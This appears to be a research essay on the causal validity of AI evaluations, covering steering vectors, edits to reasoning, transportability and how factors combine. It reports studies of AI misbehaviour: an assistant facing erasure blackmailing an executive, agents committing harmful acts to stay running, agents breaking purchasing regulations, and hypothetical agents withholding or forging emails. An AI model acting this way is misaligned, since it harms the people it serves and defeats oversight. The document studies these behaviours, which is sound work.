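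Another remedy is to steer less where less steering is needed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared uniform steering with two more selective methods in Qwen3.6-27B. Uniform steering left activations as far as about 50 units from their target for honesty and 100 for compassion. With the selective methods, the distance reached only about 15 for honesty and stayed near zero for compassion.

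### Predicting where steering works

Excessive strength is not the only reason steering fails. Bas and Novak found that steering scored slightly higher than instructions for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but far lower for imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that a steering vector can shift a general disposition but cannot supply facts about someone's life.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test to run before steering. The test applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer, and its score is the fraction of cases in which the correct next word ranks first. Across 24 concepts, the highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. For continents, the score was 0.70, and steering raised the target word's probability by 77 percentage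 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For odd and even numbers, the score was below 0.05, and the effect was typically less than one percentage point.

At the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero for five families of factual questions and steering had no effect. A separate network could still recover most of the answers from that layer, so the information was present in a form that adding a vector could not use. Billa also measured how much small random pushes at each layer changed the output. Steering tended to work worst at the layers where these pushes changed the output most (a rank correlation of −0.71), although steering effects also vary with depth. All these results concern completions of a single word or number.

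Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering vector. But Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between separation and success. The results may differ because Bas and Novak measured the size of the gap between the groups, while Braun compared that gap with the spread within each group, which matters because widely scattered examples can overlap even when the gap is large.

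### Directions that look the same under small pushes

People often interpret a successful steering vector as the model's own representation of a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't justify this. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the output logits with respect to the activation. A small push αv changes the logits by approximately αJv. If another vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

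J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ then have the same effect, so we cannot tell from the effect which one the model uses. If one such v₀ exists, there are infinitely many, because any multiple of it also works.

Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to the steering vectors for five traits in two models. With ten random directions per trait, trait scores differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. For sentiment in Llama, two extraction methods produced vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but had similar scores. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

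The logits differ much more than the trait scores. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by 43.7 units, and adding a perpendicular direction of equal length moved them by 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved them more, by 57.8. But the replacement also removes the original vector's effect, and two unrelated shifts of 43.7 and 40.9 would combine to about 60. The comparison is therefore not evidence that the perpendicular direction has no effect on the model.

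Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions don't affect the output by counting those along which natural activations vary little, which gave about 94% of dimensions in Llama. But a direction can have little natural variation and still affect the output. In Grant and colleagues' circuit, the third unit never activates naturally, yet the output responds strongly to it. Along a direction with no natural variation, even a small push puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the low-variation directions are the same ones that don't affect the output.

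The mathematical result still holds for small pushes, but its error grows with α². To see how equivalent directions can separate, suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, both starting at zero, and the output is

a + max(0, b − 2)

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have identical effects up to a strength of 2, so no test below that strength could distinguish them. At a strength of 3 the outputs are 3 and 4, and at 10 they are 10 and 18.

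The limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived leads to the same conclusion for language models. At very high strengths, the output depends on the direction of the whole steering vector, including any v₀ that had no effect at low strengths, so v and v + v₀ will generally give different outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested strengths only up to 3. Even if two vectors are interchangeable in that range, a developer who wants to steer harder has to test them again at the higher strength.

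### Sentences inserted into a model's reasoning

Unnatural edits can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers often edit this text to find which steps matter. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

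Macar and colleagues studied four models in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that a company will erase it at 5pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In some runs, the assistant blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this, such as doubts or ethical considerations, and did the same in runs that led to whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, or taken from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

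Inserting off-policy sentences changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, including reductions of up to 100%. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. The table shows how the reasoning changed immediately after each insertion.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: change of plan |
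|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the other sentences, but changed their plans only slightly more often in response to them. The immediate reaction therefore doesn't explain the large difference in final behaviour. One reason is that a new plan isn't necessarily better. In one run, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model from a plan involving a passcode towards exploiting the executive's affair.

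A model computes the same probabilities from the same text whoever wrote it, so the resampled sentences must have worked better because of their wording or how well they fitted the preceding text. Some may have been more specific or more forceful, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of naturalness. But it does show that a weak response to a handwritten doubt is poor evidence that doubt has no influence.

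Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning can also understate its importance, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning until the idea stayed out. All types of sentence had looked about equally important when replaced only once, but after repeated resampling, sentences that formed a plan mattered most and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the outcome.

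Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found a comparable pattern inside a network. They collected 37 cases in which Qwen3-32B answered a question correctly but failed on a reworded version. They then shifted one attention component's activation toward its value on the original wording, which restored the correct answer in 16 cases. Random shifts of the same size restored it in none of 148 attempts. A researcher who tried only random shifts might have concluded that the component was irrelevant. Even the shift toward the original value did not reproduce the full effect of restoring the original wording, because the rest of the network was still processing the reworded question.

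### Why researchers still make artificial edits

Natural inputs usually differ in several ways at once. A real email about a delay may also have an angrier tone, a different sender and more recipients than other emails, so comparing real emails would not show which difference makes the agent withhold it. A researcher can instead add only the announcement of a delay to an otherwise unchanged message. The result may read oddly, but any change in behaviour must come from the addition. Patching a single component of the model has the same advantage, because any change of wording alters more than one component.

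Testing some claims also requires putting a network in states it would not reach by itself. Grant and colleagues point out that researchers who believe a network ignores a certain direction may want to check by pushing activations along it.

Whether a state is unnatural also depends on who controls the model. Bas and Novak found that steering could raise a model's score for hallucination (making things up) by more than 60 points compared with instructions. Steering adds vectors to a model's activations, which anyone who has downloaded the model can do, though an ordinary user cannot. A developer who publishes a model's weights should therefore expect steered states to occur in use.

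Artificial edits can reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Suppose a company steers its email agent towards deadline pressure and finds that the agent forges a reply while its writing is still coherent. The company now knows that the network can produce forgeries, and has an example to study. To show that deadlines cause forgery in ordinary use, it would need to find real instructions and messages that lead the agent to forge a reply without steering.

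## Whether an effect found in one context holds in another

A manager might well write "Your main goal is to finish the project on time" in an email agent's instructions. If a second company copies the sentence into its email agent's instructions, the change is as small and natural as it was at the first. The effect may still differ, because the agent there reads different messages, uses different tools and may be at the end of a long exchange.

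### When an effect carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to apply causal effects found by experiments in one population to another that researchers can only observe. They complain that earlier work on external validity mostly lists threats and rarely gives conditions under which a transfer is justified. They say researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions invite criticism.

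Their method begins with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The researcher marks each variable that may respond differently to its causes in the two populations. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the marks as unobserved factors that could produce such differences. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that it responds to its causes in the same way in both populations.

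An effect found in one population carries over to another if researchers can rewrite the expression for it so that every term that needs an experiment comes from the first population and every term specific to the second needs only observation. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the exact rule and cites a proof that it is sufficient and necessary.

The simplest case is a difference in the proportions of message types. Suppose the email agent receives two types, and the first company has measured the sentence's effect on each.

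| Type of message | Rise in withholding | Share at first company | Share at second company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a delay | 11 points | 20% | 60% |
| Routine | 1 point | 80% | 40% |

The average rise at the first company is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1, or 3 points. With the second company's shares, it is 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1, or 7 points. In general,

effect in target = Σ (share of type w in target) × (effect on type w in study)

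The second company needs only to count its messages, provided that each type responds alike at both companies.

Now suppose that 50% of the second company's messages announce delays, 40% are routine and 10% report dangerous faults, which the first company never received. The two known types contribute 5.9 points to the average effect. If the agent never withholds fault reports when the sentence is absent, the sentence's effect on them could be anything from 0 to 100 points, so the average effect across all messages lies between 5.9 and 15.9 points. More data from the first company would not narrow this range. Researchers could predict an average effect of 6.6 points for the other 90% of messages alone, but the company probably cares most about the fault reports.

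Some differences between contexts need no correction, and correcting for them causes an error. Suppose the second company has the same mix of messages as the first, but its staff use different labels when they archive them, and the agent never sees the labels. Staff at the first company label only delay announcements "urgent", while staff at the second label half of all messages "urgent". Reweighting by the label would predict a rise of 6 points at the second company, although the true rise is still 3.

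In other cases the companies differ in something that happens after the intervention. Suppose that, with the sentence in place, the agent opens the project calendar in 25% of runs at the first company. It withholds the message in 11% of those runs and in 3% of the others, which gives the overall 5%. If it opens the calendar in 75% of runs at the second company, it should withhold the message in 9% of runs there. This calculation assumes that opening the calendar has the same consequences at both companies, and that no hidden feature of the messages influences both calendar use and withholding.

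### Checking the assumptions

Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, in *From Local to Global* (2019), state three conditions for reweighting. Treatment must be as good as random in the study population. Every combination of traits in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the study. Finally, among cases with the same measured traits, outcomes with or without treatment must not differ systematically between the study and the target.

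Researchers who rerun a model meet the condition on random treatment automatically, and the fault reports violate the one on traits. The condition on outcomes is the hardest to check, but the second company can test one of its consequences before adding the sentence. Suppose that without the sentence the agent withholds 6% of delay announcements and 1% of routine messages at the first company, which gives the 2% average. Delay announcements make up 60% of messages at the second company, so the rate there should be 4%. If the agent withholds 20% there, something other than the mix of messages differs between the companies, and the prediction of a 7-point rise is suspect. A rate of 4% would be reassuring but would not prove that the effect carries over.

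The effect of a perturbation could depend on the agent's tools, the language of the office or the rest of the instructions. A study at one company cannot show how these alter the effect, however many messages it covers, because they are the same for every message.

### One natural experiment in 61 countries

Economists have tested extrapolation directly by repeating one natural experiment in many places. Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. A child's sex is close to random, so each census resembles an experiment. Joshua Angrist and William Evans used this pattern in the United States to study how children affect mothers' work.

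Dehejia and colleagues repeated the analysis in 142 census samples from 61 countries, covering nearly 12 million married women aged 21 to 35. In 128 of the samples, they could also measure the effect on whether mothers worked. On average, having two children of the same sex raised the probability of a third by about 4 percentage points, but the effect varied far more between samples than chance would explain.

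They also found that the United States in 1980 was the single sample that best predicted all the others. The table shows what happens if a researcher applies the American effect of 6.1 points unchanged to other countries.

| Target | Measured effect | Prediction minus measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1982 | 4.9 points | 1.2 |
| Greece, 1981 | 7.6 points | −1.5 |
| Mexico, 1990 | 3.1 points | 3.0 |
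| Kenya, 1989 | −0.4 points | 6.5 |
| China, 1990 | 15.0 points | −8.9 |

The experiment itself may be invalid in China, because some parents there choose the sex of their children. Dehejia and colleagues therefore repeated part of their analysis without China, India, Vietnam and Nepal, and the results barely changed.

To find out what drives the errors, they predicted each sample's effect from each of the others, adjusting for differences in the women's own traits, such as age and education. They then compared the errors with differences between the countries. When two samples were alike in the measured respects, the average error was close to zero. For most traits, such as education, income per head and women's employment, the error grew by 5 to 10 percentage points with each standard deviation of difference, which is more than the average effect. Geographical distance made no significant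 difference to predictions about a third child.

The size of these errors is hard to reconcile with the effects measured in each country. For mothers' work, a difference of one standard deviation in women's employment was associated with an error of about 15 points. But the measured effects on work all lie between −2.3 and 2.5 points, so applying one country's effect unchanged to another could not produce an error above 5 points. Perhaps the adjustment for individual traits added error, or the analysis picked up differences in overall employment rates. The finding that predictions are better between similar countries is more secure than the exact rate at which they get worse as countries differ more, since the measured effects on having a third child also tend to be larger in richer countries.

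Dehejia and colleagues also predicted each sample from all the others and compared two sorts of adjustment. Adjusting for women's individual traits improved predictions about a third child somewhat and predictions about work hardly at all. Adjusting for traits of the country, such as income per head and women's employment, improved both much more. For the email agent, the type of message is like an individual trait, and the office's tools and language are like traits of a country. If the same pattern holds, reweighting by message type will correct only a small part of the error.

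### How many settings a prediction needs

Dehejia and colleagues then imagined a researcher in each census year who could use only earlier samples. A statistical model chose the earlier sample that seemed most comparable to the target. Until 1985, the average error in a given year ranged from about −5 to 8 points, and afterwards from about −3 to 2. By 1985 the researcher would have had 54 samples. Using the nearest country also worked fairly well once there were many samples, but was less reliable when there were few.

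Adding more samples shrank the statistical error in the predictions almost to nothing, but effects still varied between countries in ways that the recorded traits did not explain. Even with more than 100 samples, a policymaker who only wanted to know whether the effect was above zero would sometimes have needed a new experiment. Recording more traits would help more than adding more women from the same countries.

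An experiment in a setting near the middle of the range of traits gives the best predictions for other settings on average, while one in a setting unlike those already studied reveals more about how effects vary. A company could likewise test its agent first in a typical office and then in unusual ones. Building fifty simulated offices would cost far less than running a national census, but the offices would differ only in the ways the company's staff thought to include.

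### Reweighting an effect on compliers

A local average treatment effect (LATE) covers only compliers. *ExtrapoLATE-ing* (2013), by Joshua Angrist and Iván Fernández-Val, examines when researchers can extend such an estimate to other people. Angrist and Fernández-Val estimate a separate LATE for each group of people with the same observed traits, then average these using each group's share of the target population, as in the calculation for message types. This works only if the average effect within each group is the same for compliers and for everyone else in the target population. In the mosquito-net example, the effect depended on reluctance, which no recorded trait captured, so reweighting could not have recovered the effect on the 22% who never bought a net.

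Bisbee, Dehejia and colleagues (2017), in *Local Instruments, Global Extrapolation*, tried this method on 139 censuses to predict how an additional child affects mothers' work. The predictions were reasonably good when there were enough other samples to draw on, and better when the two settings had similar traits.

### A steering vector that reversed

In a more extreme example, the same intervention on the same language model had opposite effects in two contexts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, with "yes" correct about half the time. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations just before the model answered, to find the direction that best predicted whether the answer was "yes". For this step they used general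 questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and asked them both in an empty context and after a prompt announcing "opposite day", when the model should give wrong answers.

They then pushed the activations along this direction and asked about the topics of two long conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as if it had.

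In an empty context, steering made the model more inclined to answer "yes", roughly as expected. The effect was similar after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation the same push made the model more inclined to answer "no". A developer who had tested the vector only in an empty context and after the long consciousness conversation would have had good reason to trust it, but would have wrongly predicted its effect after the chakras conversation.

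The model's accuracy without steering also changed, though mainly on questions related to the conversation.

| Questions | Empty context | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

A developer who checked the model with general questions during the chakras conversation would have found 95% accuracy and might have concluded that little had changed.

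A smaller push would not necessarily have prevented the reversal. Let M be the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and let g be the gradient of M at the current activation. A small push αv changes M by approximately α(g · v). The conversation changes the activations and therefore g, so g · v can be positive in one context and negative in another. Reducing α then shrinks the effect but doesn't correct its direction. A gradient calculated after the chakras conversation might have predicted the reversal, but one calculated in an empty context could not. Lampinen and colleagues did not establish which mechanism causes the reversal.

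They also looked for a direction in the activations that separates true answers from false ones while the model processes an answer. For questions related to the conversation, this separation reversed after both long conversations, so that false answers looked true and vice versa. The effect of steering reversed after only one of them. The two measurements concern different positions in the text, but the mismatch means that a reversed representation does not reliably predict that steering will reverse too.

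The role the model plays seems to matter more than the topic. The separation changed much less when the model had written a science-fiction story, even one about a conscious language model. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the separation switched back and forth with each speaker. The changes were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, so their results show that a reversal can happen but not how common it is.

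### Naming the quantity and the interventions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such surprises often arise because researchers do not specify what they have measured. They want every claim about a model's internals to name its estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question) and the class of interventions the claim covers. They also want researchers to say which other explanations fit the evidence equally well.

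Judea Pearl's causal ladder sorts claims into three rungs, illustrated here with a model's refusal of harmful requests. The lowest rung is association, such as whether certain activations predict refusal. The middle rung is intervention, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung is the counterfactual, such as whether a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had got past its safeguards. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

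A steering experiment belongs on the middle rung because it shows how the output varies with α on the prompts tested. To conclude that the model represents honesty along that direction, researchers would also need evidence that the vector keeps its meaning across contexts and affects nothing besides honesty. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

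The gap between interventions and counterfactuals may be smaller for language models than for people, because researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed. But Joshi and colleagues consider it an open question under what conditions such a change gives the true counterfactual, because the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

An explanation that fits every input perfectly can hold for patches from real inputs but fail for arbitrary edits. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that receives two pairs of zeros and ones and answers 1 if both pairs match or neither does. Two internal units are equal exactly when the first pair matches, so it seems natural to interpret their equality as a "match" signal. That explanation is correct for every patch that uses values from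 a real input, where equal units are always both zero. If a researcher instead sets both units to 5, they are equal, but the network responds as though the first pair did not match.

### Whether success on held-out tasks is enough

A pragmatic researcher might reply that this vocabulary is unnecessary if a method works on tasks that weren't used to develop it. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would mean progress towards their ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the test.

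The steering results partly support both sides. Asking new questions in an empty context would not have revealed the reversal, and neither would adding the consciousness conversation. The pragmatist can say that the developer should have tested more varied conversations. But deciding which conversations are varied enough requires a view about which differences matter, and that view is an assumption about transportability. Stating the estimand as "the effect on yes/no answers in an empty context" would at least have made clear that it did not cover the chakras conversation.

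Yet nobody could have predicted the reversal from the careful wording either. Lampinen and colleagues found it by running the conversation. Joshi and colleagues hope that causal analysis will identify in advance which changes of context make a method fail, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this prospectively.

The fertility study suggests that the pragmatic approach is sufficient when researchers can compare predictions with measured effects in many settings. Dehejia and colleagues, who had dozens of settings, included traits such as income and location because they tend to predict differences between countries. They didn't claim that these traits cause the effect to vary, and their predictions still improved. The email company could make similar comparisons for delay announcements by testing the agent in many offices, but not for dangerous fault reports, because it has no examples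 of them.

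## Whether effects measured one at a time add up

A new deployment usually differs from the test setting in several ways. Researchers can seldom test every combination, because even twelve factors with two values each produce 4,096 combinations. So they estimate each factor's effect separately and add the effects together. This works only if the factors don't alter one another's effects, and whether they do depends partly on the scale researchers use to measure effects.

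### One set of tests, three predictions

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, and a deadline, a threat of replacement and the absence of human review each multiply the odds of misbehaviour by four when applied alone. Each factor then raises the odds from 1:99 to 4:99 and the rate from 1% to 3.9%. Several rules for combining the factors fit these results.

| Factors present | Percentage points add | Odds multiply | Rates multiply |
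|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Two | 6.8% | 13.9% | 15.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 39% | 59% |

Tests of single factors fill only the first two rows, where the columns are identical, so they cannot show which column is right.

Testing two factors together would distinguish the first column from the others. Telling 13.9% from 15.1% is harder, because an estimate from 1,000 runs has a margin of error of about two percentage points. With all three factors present, 100 runs would usually be enough to tell the columns apart.

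Two factors are additive on a scale if each has the same effect on that scale whether or not the other is present. The interaction is the amount by which they depart from this:

I = f(p₁₁) − f(p₁₀) − f(p₀₁) + f(p₀₀)

Here p₁₁ is the rate with both factors, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with only one, and p₀₀ is the rate with neither. The function f sets the scale, with f(p) = p for percentage points and f(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) for log-odds. Effects that multiply the odds add on the log-odds scale.

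The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale f. If the rate with two factors is 10%, it is 3.2 points higher than adding their separate effects predicts, so the factors seem to reinforce each other. But the odds are 31% lower than multiplying their separate odds ratios predicts, so on the log-odds scale the factors seem to weaken each other. Both descriptions are correct. A change of scale cannot remove an interaction in which one factor reverses another's effect, as the chakras conversation reversed the effect of the steering vector in Gemma.

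Knowing the mechanism would help in choosing the scale on which to add effects. If each factor gives the agent a separate reason to misbehave, and any one reason is enough, small probabilities nearly add, and the three factors together give 9.4%. If the agent instead decides by choosing between two words, and each factor adds a fixed amount to the difference between their logits, the odds multiply exactly. But agents usually act after writing many words, so their odds may not multiply exactly.

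The choice of scale matters most near 0% and 100%. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed ten models in dilemmas where a harmful act would serve an assigned loyalty or keep the agent running. In the baseline version, 70.3% of runs ended with a harmful act. They then changed one feature of the baseline at a time. Leaving the goal implicit lowered the rate to 44.2%, and holding the agent responsible lowered it to 57.6%. The rate fell less when the environment refused harmful actions (64.1%) or the agent was told to follow rules strictly (65.6%).

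Adding these four effects in percentage points predicts a combined rate of 21%, and multiplying their odds ratios predicts 22%. Both predictions could still be wrong, because the four changes could interact on either scale. For changes that increase harm, adding percentage points can give impossible rates. A utilitarian instruction and weak warnings from the environment each raised the rate to 98.7%, and adding the two effects predicts 127%.

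### Twelve factors varied at random

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models in 11 environments. Six of the 12 factors they studied are strategic, meaning they affect what an AI pursuing a goal would gain or risk by misbehaving. These are a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and what people want, a threat to the AI, human review of its actions, whether misbehaviour would succeed, and whether its reasoning is private. The other six are instructions on three subjects (misalignment, independence and reasoning), the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

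An environment that includes all these factors has about 7.4 million combinations of values, so most combinations never occurred in the data. To estimate the effects anyway, the researchers fitted their logistic regression to randomly drawn combinations:

ln(odds of unsanctioned behaviour) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The intercept b is the starting point for a particular model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the amount that factor i adds at its current value. The formula has no interaction terms. When the researchers pool data from several models and environments, they also give each factor the same effect in all of them.

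If factors do interact, each coefficient still measures a factor's average effect over the combinations in the sample. The researchers included a goal in 89% of runs and a conflict in 75%, because they expected more misbehaviour in those runs. The estimated effect of a threat therefore mostly describes agents that have a goal.

### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues reworked their environments until misbehaviour appeared, which could have created false effects. Suppose they write 20 versions of a scenario in which the AI faces a threat, run each 100 times, and keep the one with the most misbehaviour. If the true rate is 1% in every version, the version they keep will still show at least three cases about 80% of the time. If they then remove the threat and run it another 100 times, the count will tend to fall back to about one, and they may wrongly conclude that the threat had increased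 misbehaviour.

Rerunning the chosen version would expose that mistake, but it would not remove a subtler problem. Wording that researchers have tuned until it works alongside a threat may work less well without one because of that tuning. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To limit it, they tested each revision on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, and looked for revisions that raised the average rate.

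This removes most of the bias towards any one combination, but runs with a goal conflict were three times as common as runs without one, so they had more influence on which revisions were kept. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this could make misbehaviour look rarer than it should in the less common combinations, but think the effect is small.

### What the twelve factors did

Goal instructions, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned actions and instructions about independence had the largest effects. A stated goal or a goal conflict increased misbehaviour in 92% of the pairs of model and environment where it had a clear effect. Whether misbehaviour would succeed made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not choosing actions mainly for their consequences. The researchers caution that this factor was often less conspicuous in the text than threats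 and conflicts.

To compare strategic with non-strategic factors, they measured how much each group improved the fit of the formula. Let A be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the others alone, and C the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

(A − B + C) / 2C

This is the Shapley value that SHAP uses, applied to two groups of factors instead of single features. If A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 55%. In the study, the share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

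The effect of goal conflict tended to grow with capability, but much of that trend comes from one environment, in which a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The study counts not sending the email as unsanctioned behaviour. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be reasonable. After the researchers excluded this environment and three others with ambiguous behaviour, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

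The size of the goal-conflict effect depends on the environment, so the two interact. The strategic share also varied widely between environments, even between the chip purchase and the similar scenarios in which an assistant selects messages for a chief executive. The goal effects carried over well between environments in direction but not in size.

### How well the additive formula fits

Järviniemi and colleagues also checked how much of the predictable variation their formula captures. For a few pairs of model and environment, they ran some combinations of factors 30 times each to estimate each combination's true rate. They compared the formula with the best prediction anyone could make from the factors. On average, a version with extra terms for details specific to each environment captured roughly half of the predictable variation, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less.

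Interactions may account for some of the unexplained half, but so may details that neither version includes. In one environment, for example, the random choice of which documents the model reviewed had a large effect. The result shows that a formula can estimate average effects well and still predict the outcome of a particular combination poorly.

The study tested directly for interactions only once, in an exploratory analysis of whether the chance for misbehaviour to succeed mattered more when the AI had a goal, when nobody reviewed its actions, or under certain reasoning instructions. It found no significant interactions. This is weak evidence that the effects add up. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so even a balanced experiment needs about four times as many runs to estimate one as precisely as a single effect. This study was unbalanced, because only about 1.7%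 of runs, or about 40 per environment for a typical model, had neither a goal nor a chance for misbehaviour to succeed.

Järviniemi and colleagues did not pursue interactions further, partly because they expected many to average out across models and environments. But a developer deploys a particular model in a particular setting, where such an interaction can still matter.

The researchers fitted each formula to the same environments it describes, so a good fit would not show that the formula can predict behaviour in a new environment. A stronger test would be to fit the formula to ten environments and use it to predict the effects in the eleventh. The code and transcripts are public, so other researchers could run this test.

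### A softer rule and a small fine

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) deliberately combined changes to an agent's prompt. The agent is a purchasing assistant that recommends one of five suppliers of printer toner. An environmental regulation covers the purchase. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charges $2,800. The prompt either states that the regulation requires certified suppliers or mentions only that a regulation exists. It may also mention a $2,400 fine that is unlikely to be imposed.

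The table shows how often five of the 12 models recommended an uncertified supplier. With the firm wording and no fine, none of the five ever did.

| Model | Softer wording only | Small fine only | Sum of the two | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 7% | 7% | 14% | 60% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 19% | 0% | 19% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 0% | 40% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 12% | 41% | 80% |
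| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 66% | 126% | 90% |

In four of the models, softening the rule's wording and naming a fine together caused far more violations than the sum of their separate effects. For Grok, testing the fine only under the firm wording would have made it seem harmless. Okamoto and colleagues think that naming a penalty turns a prohibition into a cost. The expected fine is then much less than the saving from breaking the rule, and a softly worded rule gives the agent little other reason to comply.

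On the log-odds scale, the evidence for an interaction is weaker. If each change multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, Kimi's results imply a violation rate of about 0.4% with neither change, and DeepSeek's imply about 1.4%. Each condition had at most 25 usable runs, so one would expect no violations at either rate. Gemini's results would require a rate of 24%, which is hard to reconcile with no violations, although its rates in the other three conditions are also imprecise. When an observed rate is near zero, it can therefore be impossible to tell whether a factor had no effect or multiplied the odds many times over.

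The design has other limits. Okamoto and colleagues single out these five models because the fine reduced their compliance under the softer wording, and it did so in only half of the 12 models. Adding the fine to the softer prompt also removes a sentence saying that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the regulation, so the fine is not the only change.

The same study found that protective measures can fail when combined with particular pressures. Telling the agent to obey all laws whatever the user asks raised Grok's compliance by 76 points, averaged over nine kinds of pressure from employees. But when the employee said the toner was urgent, and the prompt used the softer wording with a small fine, Grok's compliance reached only 12% with this instruction. In the same situation, the instruction raised Qwen 3.5's compliance from 0% to 100% and left DeepSeek's at 0%.

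### When one person's treatment affects another

All the factors so far act on one agent at a time. If a company deploys thousands of agents, or a government offers a subsidy to everyone, the effect on each may depend on who else receives the treatment. Economists and statisticians call this interference. It means that a person's outcome has to be written as Yᵢ(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), which depends on everyone's treatment, instead of Yᵢ(tᵢ), which depends only on their own. We can then learn little about the effect of treating everyone from an experiment that treats a few people.

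*General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) examines how tuition subsidies affect college enrolment. Researchers usually estimate this effect by comparing students who face different tuition fees. Each student's choice barely affects the labour market, so wages stay about the same. But a national subsidy could draw in enough students to lower the wages of graduates relative to other workers, which would make college less attractive. An analysis that holds wages fixed is called partial equilibrium, and one that lets them adjust is called general equilibrium.

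In a model of the American economy of the mid-1980s, a tax-funded $500 college subsidy raised attendance by 5.3% when wages were held fixed, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust. Both are relative increases from a starting attendance rate of about 45%.

The small-scale estimate was close for the people whom the subsidy drew into college. Their gain in earnings was about 29% with wages fixed and 28% with wages adjusting. The estimates differed in how many people enrolled. The subsidy was not especially large, but the extrapolation failed because everyone was eligible. A small incentive for each person added up to a large change in the market.

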